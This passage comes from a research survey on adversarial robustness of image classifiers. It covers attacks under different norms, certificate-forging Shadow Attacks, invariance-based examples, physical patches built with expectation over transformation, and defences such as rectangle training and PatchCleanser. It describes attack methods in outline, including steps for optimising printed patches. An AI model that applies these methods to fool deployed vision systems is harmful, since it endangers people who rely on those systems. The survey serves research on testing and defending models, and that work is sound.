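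Still, the two sets overlap a good deal. An ℓ2 attack falls outside the ℓ∞ set only if it changes some value by more than eight steps, and an attack of length 0.5 can do this to at most 254 of the 3,072 values. An attack that spreads its changes evenly stays inside. A network that withstands one kind of attack could therefore plausibly have some resistance to the other.

Shifting an image by one pixel can take it outside both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits. Suppose the left half of a 32 by 32 image is black and the right half is white. Shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column from white to black, which changes 96 colour values by 255 steps each. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance is about 9.8, almost 20 times the usual limit, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

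### Attacks under another norm

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against two kinds of attacker. The ℓ∞ attacker could change every colour value by up to four steps. The ℓ1 attacker could make changes whose sizes added up to at most 2,000 steps, such as changing 20 values by 100 steps each. Robustness to one of these attackers guarantees almost no robustness to the other. A network that resists every allowed ℓ∞ change is guaranteed to resist ℓ1 changes only up to a total of four steps, and a network that resists every allowed ℓ1 change is guaranteed to resist ℓ∞ changes only up to about two-thirds of a step per value.

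Training a network against ℓ∞ attacks made it somewhat robust to ℓ1 attacks, but far less than training against ℓ1 attacks directly. On 1,000 test images, the ℓ∞-trained network classified 71.0% correctly under ℓ∞ attack and 16.4% under ℓ1 attack. An undefended network scored 0.0% under both. The ℓ1-trained network scored 66.2% under ℓ1 attack, and more of its robustness carried over, with a score of 53.4% under ℓ∞ attack.

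Robustness carried over less well on handwritten digits. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 and then attacked it with ℓ2 changes of up to 2. All the ℓ2 attacks together reduced its accuracy to 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for the undefended network. Testing with PGD alone would have overstated the network's robustness, because accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under Boundary Attack, which needs no gradient.

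The network's first layer had learned to largely ignore pixel values below 0.3, which suits MNIST because most pixels in a digit image are completely black, with a value of 0. An ℓ∞ attacker could not raise a black pixel past that threshold. An ℓ2 attacker could, but the gradient at a black pixel was zero, so PGD could not use it to choose which pixels to raise. The ℓ∞ training had unintentionally obfuscated the gradient for ℓ2 attacks. Measuring carry-over with gradient attacks alone may therefore overestimate it.

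Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in a simple setting, robustness to one norm rules out robustness to another. Each input in their model has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong number that usually equals y, and d weak numbers. Each weak number follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η is small. With d = 3,072 and η = 0.036, a single weak number is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of the weak numbers' sum matches y about 98% of the time.

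An attacker who can change every number by 2η, or 0.072, can make the weak numbers look as if they came from the other class while barely changing the strong one, so a classifier that uses only the strong number withstands this attack. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can reverse the strong number but has little influence on the sum of the weak ones, so a classifier that uses only the weak numbers withstands that attack.

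No classifier can withstand both attacks. Suppose the first attacker alters an input of class −1 and the second alters an input of class +1, so that both altered inputs have a strong number typical of −1 and weak numbers typical of +1. The altered inputs have the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, and on average it does no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

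Photographs are much more complicated than this, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the result holds for them. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1-trained network kept more than half of its accuracy under both attacks, so the conflict between the two kinds of robustness is milder there.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height, which is three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, giving 775 combinations, few enough to test every one. Their hardened networks were similar to those of Mądry and colleagues.

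| Data | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞-hardened | 80.21% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞-hardened | 98.65% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |

In tests of hardened models, robustness did not reliably carry over to shifts and rotations. On CIFAR-10, hardening raised accuracy by about three percentage points under the worst combination of shift and rotation, but lowered it under shifts or rotations alone. Hardening did substantial harm on MNIST, where shifts of at most three pixels reduced the hardened network's accuracy by almost two-thirds. The study also found that an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 75.96% to 31.42%, but it did not test a hardened one.

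A 30-degree rotation is easy to see and can push the corners of a picture out of the frame. To check whether this lost content caused the errors, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still fell to 6.55%.

The gradient is a poor guide to which rotation and shift will fool a classifier. The loss has many low local maxima as the angle and position vary, and PGD gets stuck on them. Against the hardened CIFAR-10 network, 200 steps of PGD left accuracy at 33.24%, while choosing the worst of ten random transformations left it at 19.38%. The second attack doesn't need the gradient, only the ability to send the classifier ten pictures.

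On CIFAR-10, training on the worst of ten random transformations raised accuracy under the full search from 2.80% to about 70%. Adding a majority vote over several slightly moved copies of each image raised it to 82%. But this robustness doesn't carry over to small perturbations. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotations and shifts alone, its accuracy was 0.0% against an ℓ∞ attacker limited to four steps.

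### Distortions that the defence did not train on

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a wider test built from eight distortions of ImageNet photographs. Some cover part of the picture with snowflakes, coloured polygons, striped noise or wood-grain rings. Others warp it, make it blocky, shift its colours in horizontal bars, or alter the numbers stored in a JPEG file.

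Each distortion has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake, and the attacker runs PGD on those settings instead of the pixels. A limit on the settings controls the strength of the distortion. The researchers used medium strength for their main results and asked people to check that pictures remained recognisable at that strength.

| Model | Training against attacks | Ordinary accuracy | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Average over the eight distortions |
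|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, length 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy across the eight distortions from 1.6% to 10.0%, and training against ℓ2 attacks raised it to 13.9%, although neither kind of training included any of the distortions. The gains were uneven. With ℓ∞ training, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 23.9% against the wood pattern but only from 0.0% to 0.7% against coloured polygons.

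A model's rank by ℓ∞ robustness is a poor guide to its rank under the distortions. DINOv2, a large vision transformer that had no adversarial training, has the highest average in the table, ahead of two networks with almost four times its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. It is also larger and more accurate on ordinary images, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is useless. The ResNet-50 rows give a fairer comparison because they all use the same architecture. Even the best model in the table fails on more than 70% of attacked images.

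Training a network to resist larger ℓ∞ changes can eventually make it less robust to other distortions. In an earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes. They scored each network on six attacks it had not trained on, relative to the accuracy of the best network trained on each attack. A score of 100 would mean that it was as accurate as those specialised networks.

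An undefended network scored 14.0 against unforeseen attacks. ℓ∞ training raised this to 42.3 at an ε of 4 steps, but the score fell to 37.5 at 16 steps and 31.8 at 32. The score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 at 4 steps to 89.1 at 16, so a researcher who ran only ℓ∞ tests would have concluded that the network was becoming more secure. ℓ2 training did better, with a best score of 50.7 against unforeseen attacks. According to the paper's abstract, current defences provide little robustness to such attacks. That seems too harsh for methods that tripled the undefended score, though they reached only about half of what specialised training achieves.

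### A different ε

Even when the norm stays the same, a network may face an attacker with a larger or smaller budget than the one it trained on. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each of five values of ε and tested all of them at every value, using 20 steps of PGD. The ResNet-18 results were:

| ε in training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
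|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Accuracy falls from left to right in every row, as it should, because each larger set contains all the smaller ones.

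Despite containment, training at the largest ε isn't best against every attacker. The network trained at 8/255 is about 6.5 points less accurate at 1/255 than the network trained for that limit, mainly because it makes more mistakes on ordinary images. In the other direction, training at 1/255 raises accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 20.50%, nearly half of what training at 8/255 achieves, even though the attacker's limit is eight times the one used in training. Hou and Liu's conclusion that robustness learned at one ε carries over poorly to others understates this transfer.

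### Certificates for mislabelled images

Certificates prove robustness, but they too cover only a specific set of perturbations. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made images that caused certified classifiers to assign the wrong label and issue a certificate for it.

Their Shadow Attack has no limit on the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. Against a classifier with randomised smoothing, the attacker picks a wrong label and looks for a change δ that minimises

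average loss for the wrong label + λ_tv · TV(δ) + λ_c · C(δ) + λ_s · Dissim(δ).

The average is over 400 copies of the altered image, each with different random noise. Since the certificate depends on how many noisy copies receive the same label, lowering this average enlarges the certificate for the wrong label. The other three terms keep the change hard to see. TV is large if neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, so it favours smooth changes. C grows with the average size of the change in each colour. Dissim is large if red, green and blue change differently, so it favours making areas lighter or darker over changing their hue. The constants λ set the weight of each term.

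A smooth change in shading can be faint and still have a large ℓ2 distance. Brightening all 150,528 values of a photograph by five steps out of 255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 7.6, far outside a certificate with a radius of 0.5.

The attack worked on nearly every image for which the classifier gave an answer. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.47 for unaltered images and 0.65 for attacked ones. The gap was smaller for networks that combined smoothing with adversarial training, at 0.60 against 0.65. On ImageNet, attacked images had a larger average radius only at the lowest noise level, 0.31 against 0.30, although Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images received larger certificates on average. At σ = 0.5, the attacked images averaged 0.38 and the unaltered ones 0.61. The researchers tried only ten target labels per ImageNet image to save computing time,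 so a fuller search might do better.

They also attacked CROWN-IBP, an ℓ∞ defence that calculates how far a bounded change to the pixels can move the network's outputs. On its larger CIFAR-10 networks, with a bound of 8/255, an average of about 33% of attacked images received a wrong label with a certificate, compared with about 29% of unaltered images that received the right label with one.

None of this contradicts the theorem behind the certificates. An altered image's certificate covers the region around that image, not the region around the original, and the certified label may still be wrong. In one ImageNet example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.13 and the mislabelled version had one of 0.24. The classifier gives a different label throughout each region, so the regions can't overlap and the two images must be at least 0.37 apart. Only an image within 0.13 of the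 original that received a different label would refute the theorem.

A defender who treats a large certified radius as evidence that nobody has tampered with an unknown image will accept the attack's forgeries. Certified accuracy on a test set remains valid, because researchers know that they started from unaltered images with correct labels.

Certificates may even help an attacker by ruling out a region that the attacker can then skip. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses them to look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. It found smaller changes than comparable attacks 74% more often and reduced the median size by more than 10%.

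### When the label should change

The usual attack changes a classifier's prediction without changing the image's true label, but a classifier can also be wrong because it keeps its prediction when an attacker changes the true label. Researchers call this an invariance-based adversarial example. Suppose someone erases the left side of a handwritten 8 until people read it as a 3. A classifier that still answers "8" is wrong, but a robustness test that compares its answer with the original label would count it as correct.

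Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that they could change the class-defining content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a deep network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which becomes small once the network has enough evidence to separate the training classes. Training therefore does little to make the network use the rest of the evidence.

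Making a classifier robust to perturbations of size up to ε can make it more likely to miss changes that alter an image's true class. Suppose ε is large enough that an image x of class A lies within distance ε of an image x* of class B. A classifier that is robust at x labels every image within ε of x as A, so it must misclassify x*.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers hardened against ℓp attacks were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers, and that such examples were found inside the ℓp sets themselves.

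*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) used human labellers to judge whether altering an image had changed its correct label, since the model's prediction stays the same in these cases. The changes were small enough that the models, including adversarially trained and certified ones, withstood them, in some cases provably. The labellers still assigned some of the altered images to a new class. The model's unchanged prediction was wrong for those images, even where it had been proven that the prediction could not change.

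Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to features in standard datasets that predict the label but are too robust, meaning that they survive larger changes to the image than the true class does. Adversarial training trains a network to rely on these features, so it still gives the same label after the object has changed.

How often this matters depends on ε and on the data. The network misclassified the invalid CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues found at 8/255, so those images aren't examples of excessive invariance. But raising ε to cover more kinds of attack would include more images whose true label is in doubt.

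### Training against several kinds of change

When robustness to one kind of change carries over poorly to others, the obvious response is to train on every kind of attack the defender can think of. The program runs all the attacks on each training image, then trains either on the most damaging result, which Tramèr and Boneh call the "max" strategy, or on all the results together, the "avg" strategy. The "max" strategy fits an attacker who picks the worst kind of change for each image. Accuracy against that attacker is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every kind of attack.

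A single network can't beat the specialised networks on average unless joint training improves on them. If defending against one attack didn't weaken the defence against another, the single network could in principle be as accurate as the weakest specialised network. The table compares this ceiling with the accuracy that the "max" strategy achieved. In the last column, the attacker could also combine two kinds of change in one image, using part of each budget.

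| Data | Attacks | Ceiling | Worst kind per image | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, rotations and shifts | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, rotations and shifts | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | Not tested |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks had 16.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and training against both raised this to 61.1%. When the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ attacks and rotations or shifts, joint training raised accuracy from 8.7% to 65.7%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only slightly, from 92.0% for the network trained on ℓ∞ alone to 91.2% for the joint ℓ∞ and ℓ1 network.

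Joint training still left a gap of about five points on CIFAR-10 and more on MNIST. The joint CIFAR-10 networks classified all their attacked training images correctly, so they had the capacity to fit both kinds of attack. They did not generalise as well to new photographs. In the three-norm MNIST test, the networks again learned the threshold trick, which worked against PGD during training but failed against attacks that need no gradient.

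Even a proof of robustness to each of two kinds of change would not cover attacks that mix them, because a mixture can lie outside both original sets. Against a linear classifier, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes is no more effective than using the better of the two alone. On CIFAR-10, this mixture lowered accuracy by only about three points, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 images. Mixing small perturbations with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by about ten points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on MNIST.

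Computing time rises in proportion to the number of attack types. Tramèr and Boneh point out that running two specialised classifiers side by side may protect against neither attack, so it is no substitute for joint training. The measured gains may also be somewhat too high. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which proposes another joint training method, suggests that random restarts could lower the figures because Tramèr and Boneh's paper did not mention using any. However, the available version of that paper reports 20 restarts for each gradient attack on CIFAR-10, so this objection is now much weaker.

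Adding a second norm to adversarial training may do little against distortions the defender hasn't anticipated. In Kang and colleagues' test on unforeseen attacks, training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice as much computation as training on ℓ2 alone and raised the best score from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image and uses no attacks, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 with almost no loss of accuracy. That is well below the scores from adversarial training, but a reasonable gain for a method that takes little computation.

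The most recent of these studies covers several values of ε within one norm. Hou and Liu trained a network that takes ε as an extra input and uses it to rescale its internal features. Their ResNet-18 version has only 4.6% more weights than an ordinary network. It scored 93.85% on unattacked CIFAR-10 images and 45.16% under attack at ε = 8/255. Separate networks, each trained for one of those conditions, scored 95.09% and 43.10%. A conventional network trained on a uniform mix of ε values scored 87.59% and 39.21%.

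A defender must choose the setting without knowing the attacker's ε, so they may not be able to get both high scores at once. Hou and Liu report that the network also performs well when the setting doesn't match the attack. The method did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A WideResNet-28-10 with the extra input scored 21.82% there at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a network of the same basic design trained only for that limit.

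## Can a printed patch or an altered object control the prediction?

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region that an attacker designs and places in a scene to control the prediction. The attacker can change this region without limit but cannot change the rest of the image. The patch can be conspicuous. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, point out that many systems act on images that no person checks, and that people who do notice a patch may take it for art.

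### A small region with no limit on the change

A 50 by 50 pixel patch covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph, or 7,500 of its 150,528 colour values. Each value in the patch can change by up to 255 brightness steps, compared with the usual limit of 4 on ImageNet. A guarantee at 4/255 therefore doesn't cover the patch, even though 95% of the picture stays the same. The ℓ2 distance can also be larger. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in the patch by half the range gives an ℓ2 distance of about 43, compared with 6.1 for changing every value in the photograph by four steps.

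An attack that a guarantee doesn't cover may still fail. Suppose the linear cat classifier from earlier has weights of +0.005 and −0.005, half their former size. Changing each colour value by up to 8/255 can then lower the score by at most 0.48, so a picture that scores 0.5 keeps its label. A 7 by 7 patch contains 147 colour values. If they start at mid-grey, the patch can lower the score by at most 0.37, so it can't change the label either.

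Now suppose the classifier puts the same total weight on only those 147 values. Its resistance to small ℓ∞ perturbations doesn't change, because that depends only on the total weight, but the patch can now lower the score by 7.7. Robustness at 8/255 doesn't measure how heavily a classifier relies on one part of the picture, so researchers have to test patches separately.

### Making an attack survive the camera

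An attacker who alters an object can't choose the exact pixel values that reach the classifier. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured how much this matters for small perturbations in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016). They printed attacked ImageNet images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal room lighting, and cropped the photographs automatically. The phone pointed roughly straight at the page. Each test used 102 images and an ordinary Inception v3 network.

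FGSM remained effective after the images were printed and photographed. With a limit of 16 brightness steps, the network correctly classified 36.3% of the attacked files and 36.4% of the photographs of their prints, compared with 79.8% of the photographs of unaltered prints. With a limit of four steps, the attack still lowered accuracy on photographs from 72.5% to 52.9%.

Kurakin and colleagues also tested an attack that was stronger on digital files but weaker once the images were printed and photographed. It takes many small steps towards the label that the network considers least likely. When each pixel could change by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, the attack reduced accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on photographs of the prints, compared with 71.1% on photographs of unaltered prints. The researchers suggest that iterative attacks depend on subtler patterns, which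 printing and photography are more likely to destroy.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) includes such disturbances in the optimisation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, look for an altered image x′ that maximises

E over τ of [ log P(y* | τ(x′)) − λ · d(τ(x′), τ(x)) ],

where τ is a random transformation such as a rotation, y* is the label the attacker wants, and E is the average over the transformations. The distance d measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The attacker proceeds as follows:

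1. Choose a range of rotations, sizes, positions, lighting conditions and camera noise.
2. Draw a random batch of transformations from that range and apply them to the current image.
3. Calculate the gradient for each result, working back through the transformation to the original pixels, and average the gradients.
4. Change the image in the direction that raises the average, and repeat with a new batch.

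For a solid object, the attacker optimises the colours on its surface. Each transformation renders a three-dimensional model of the object from a random viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, every pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to calculate. A wider range of viewpoints generally requires larger changes to the surface, because a single pattern must work from all of them.

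Brown and colleagues use the same idea for patches. They maximise

E over x, l and τ of [ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, τ)) ],

where A transforms the patch p and pastes it into image x at location l. The formula has no distance term, so the patch can look like anything. It also averages over many background images, which means that the attacker can print one patch and use it in scenes they have never seen.

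### The main demonstrations

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to make a 3D-printed turtle that an ordinary Inception v3 network usually classified as a rifle. Of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, the network labelled 82 "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label and classified 2 correctly. A printed baseball was less successful, with 59% of photographs labelled "espresso", 31% given another wrong label and 10% classified correctly. The network classified the unaltered prints correctly every time.

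A larger simulated test used ten objects, with 20 target labels for each. The network classified each of the 200 altered objects from 100 random positions and gave the target label 83.4% of the time on average, though the rate was much lower for some objects. All these attacks altered the object's whole surface, so they are not patches.

Brown and colleagues optimised a patch jointly on five ImageNet networks to make them predict "toaster". One of these networks, VGG16, classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the printed patch beside the banana, its prediction changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

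Brown and colleagues also tested patches of different sizes digitally, pasting each size at random places in 400 images. An ordinary picture of a toaster worked much less well than an optimised patch, while a patch disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effectiveness. They think patches exploit how classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which object is most prominent, and the patch is more prominent to it than any real object.

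The printed patch worked best within 20 degrees of upright. It also fooled a phone app that the researchers had not used when optimising the patch, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

Road signs are the other well-known target. Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white blocks on signs to make a classifier label them as different signs. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) reports that the attack had high targeted success rates against standard road-sign classifiers under various environmental conditions. Athalye and colleagues called an early version's results limited, though they were looking for attacks that work across any range of viewpoints the attacker chooses. Another survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), describes a later patch aimed at automatic check-outs.

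These demonstrations show that physical attacks can control ordinary classifiers. They don't show whether adversarial training or randomised smoothing would have stopped them.

### Hardened networks under physical attack

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested both defences against three attacks: coloured glasses frames that prevent a network from recognising a face, stickers on a stop sign, and a patch at a random position. All three were simulated on digital images, which is easier for the attacker because the pattern doesn't have to survive printing or a change of viewpoint. A hardened network might therefore do better against real stickers than it did in these tests.

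The face network distinguished ten people in 224 by 224 pictures. The glasses frames covered 6.5% of the pixels, and the attacker had full knowledge of the network. The best version adversarially trained at a limit of 8 brightness steps was less than 40% accurate under strong attacks and less than 70% accurate on ordinary pictures, where the undefended network was 98.94% accurate. Accuracy with randomised smoothing was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often fell almost to zero.

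It is unsurprising that smoothing failed, because its certificates cover only small changes. Wu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation (σ) of up to 1 and classified 1,000 noisy copies of each picture, which limits the certified ℓ2 radius to about 2.5. The glasses contain about 9,800 colour values. If each one changes by a quarter of the brightness range, the ℓ2 distance is about 25, ten times the largest possible radius.

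The defences worked better on stop signs. Under the strongest sticker attack, the undefended network recognised 25% of the signs, the best adversarially trained network 42.5% and the best smoothed network 62.5%. The test had only 40 signs, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points.

The patch test covered both datasets and a range of sizes. For the adversarially trained networks in the table, the limit rose in stages from 4 to 16 steps. Smoothing uses σ = 0.5. The last column shows the defence that Wu and colleagues proposed.

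| Images | Share covered by patch | Undefended | Adversarial training | Smoothing | Training on rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | None | 99.30% | 94.15% | 97.66% | 99.30% |
| Faces | 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 81.05% | 98.72% |
| Faces | 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 58.83% | 97.83% |
| Faces | 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 26.55% | 81.24% |
| Faces | 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 14.74% | 24.19% |
| Road signs | None | 98.38% | 96.77% | 95.39% | 94.69% |
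| Road signs | 5% | 75.87% | 86.93% | 83.28% | 90.68% |
| Road signs | 10% | 58.62% | 70.21% | 68.17% | 88.41% |
| Road signs | 20% | 33.10% | 51.13% | 48.79% | 72.30% |
| Road signs | 25% | 22.47% | 40.77% | 33.10% | 58.71% |

On faces, adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to small patches. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained eight versions with different settings. With a 5% patch, all eight did worse than the undefended network, with accuracies from 21.80% to 57.38%. With a 10% patch, six of the eight still did worse. With patches of 20% or 25%, all eight did better than the undefended network but still misclassified more than 70% of the faces.

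These networks had learned the task they were trained for. The adversarially trained face network in the table scored 73.62% under 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 8 brightness steps, while the undefended one scored 0%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the usual threat model is a poor match for physical attacks.

The paper's phrase "limited effectiveness" is fair overall but obscures a large difference between the datasets. On road signs, both defences improved accuracy at every patch size in the table. The paper's comparison also understates how well smoothing worked on faces, because it uses σ = 1, which did worse than σ = 0.5 against every patch except the largest.

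In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) used much more varied images. They optimised ten 50-by-50-pixel patches, each for a different label, and added them at random positions and angles to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s lost 13.0 to 15.5 percentage points of accuracy, while three ordinary networks lost 19.6 to 28.4 points. Every adversarially trained network lost less than every ordinary one, although Pintor and colleagues call the losses similar.

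The patches produced the attacker's chosen label on the hardened networks at most 0.5% of the time. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the researchers had optimised the patches against three other networks, all undefended. Wang and colleagues found that small perturbations also rarely transfer from an ordinary network to a hardened one. A patch optimised against the hardened network could be much more effective, and Pintor and colleagues accept that such an attack would measure resistance more accurately.

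In this test, a network trained on far more images, but without adversarial training, did better than the three adversarially trained networks. It kept 77.4% accuracy with the patches in place, and none of the three was that accurate even without a patch.

### Training on adversarial rectangles

Wu and colleagues' own defence keeps the method of adversarial training but changes the attack. Glasses, stickers and patches all cover part of the object, so they trained on a simple attack that does the same:

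1. Slide a grey rectangle across the training image and calculate the loss at each position.
2. Leave the rectangle where the loss is highest.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside it, allowing each colour value to change by up to half the brightness range.
4. Train the network to give the altered image its original, correct label.

Trying every position is slow, even when the rectangle moves several pixels at a time. A faster version uses the gradient to find the most sensitive areas and tries only 30 positions on a face or 10 on a road sign. It was slightly less effective against the glasses and stickers.

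The training rectangles covered about 10% of a face or 5% of a road sign. On faces with a 10% patch, the network trained with them was 97.83% accurate, compared with 41.21% for the undefended network. The best version recognised 90.5% of stop signs under the strongest sticker attack. Training with rectangles also protected against adversarial glasses far better than earlier defences did. The glasses frames and scattered stickers have different shapes from the rectangles, so the network had learned to do more than ignore rectangles. The training did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures of faces, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures of road signs by several percentage points.

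The protection weakens when the patch is much larger than the rectangles used in training. When the patch grew from 20% to 25% of a face picture, accuracy fell from 81.24% to 24.19%. Training on squares instead of oblong rectangles raised accuracy against the 25% patch to 44.14% but lowered it against the 20% patch to 63.23%. The training also does not include faint changes to the whole picture, so a classifier that resists rectangles may not resist small perturbations.

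### Certificates for patches

Wu and colleagues left open whether a defender could prove robustness to attacks that cover part of an image. *PatchCleanser* (2021) proposes a defence that offers provable robustness to these attacks and works with any image classifier.

Masking makes such a proof possible. Suppose an image of 224 by 224 pixels contains at most one patch, no larger than 50 by 50. The defender can use 36 overlapping masks of 79 by 79 pixels, placed so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. The defender classifies the image once under each mask and accepts the label if all 36 results agree. If they disagree, the defender takes each masked image whose label differs from the most common one and classifies it again with each of the 36 masks added in turn. If a label stays the same under all 36 added masks, the defender accepts it. If no label passes this test, the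 defender accepts the most common label from the first round.

The certificate applies to every picture that the classifier labels correctly under all pairs of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to such a picture, one of the first masks hides it, so the classifier gives the right label at least once and can't give the same wrong label under every mask. If the right label is in the minority, the classifier still gives it under every second mask, because the patch is already hidden, and the defender accepts it. If a wrong label is in the minority, one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label, so the defender rejects the wrong one. The defender therefore always accepts the right label, whatever pattern the attacker prints.

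One drawback is that two masks can hide up to a quarter of the picture. If they cover a small object completely, the classifier can't recognise it and the picture gets no certificate. Each prediction also requires at least 36 runs of the classifier, and more when the answers differ.

The certificate also depends on the assumed number and size of patches. A single mask can fail to cover two stickers that are far apart, a pair of glasses that spans the face, or the altered shell of a turtle. The relevant size is the patch's size in the picture, so a sticker that a mask would cover from ten metres away may be too large from two metres. A defender can use bigger masks, but they hide more of the object.

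### When the attacker changes the patch

A defender may also train on a particular patch after discovering it. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on vision-language models adapted for infrared cameras. These models connect images with text, and the main target was a version of CLIP, which labels an image by comparing it with written class names. An attack succeeded if the model labeled a picture of a person as anything else.

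The patch was a grid of curved lines, with each side a quarter of the person's height. The attacker had no access to the gradient but could read the model's internal description of each image. The search for a patch used expectation over transformation (EOT) and simulated folds in clothing. On digital images, the patch succeeded 94.33% of the time against the main target and between 34.33% and 61.67% of the time against three other models, with a separate patch for each.

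In the physical test, a person wore cold material in the shape of the patch under an outer garment. The material showed up on the infrared camera, and the attack succeeded in about 71% of video frames indoors, at distances of 6.2 to 11.0 metres, and 74% outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 metres.

Hu and colleagues then retrained the main target model on images containing randomly transformed copies of the patch. The original patch's success rate fell from 94.33% to 15.33%, but a new patch optimised against the retrained model succeeded 78.00% of the time. Repairing the image before classification reduced the original patch's success rate to 45.33%, or to 24.67% if the defender knew where the patch was. The researchers did not report a new patch designed to defeat the repair.

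The retrained model had mostly learned to resist one pattern. Similarly, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples failed against PGD. The infrared result is strong evidence against relying on a known patch for training, but it doesn't show that Wu and colleagues' training on rectangles would fail in the same way. Their training is broader because it computes a new pattern for each training image. Hu and colleagues also did not test a model hardened against small perturbations.

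## Can ordinary pictures, words or generated images control the prediction?

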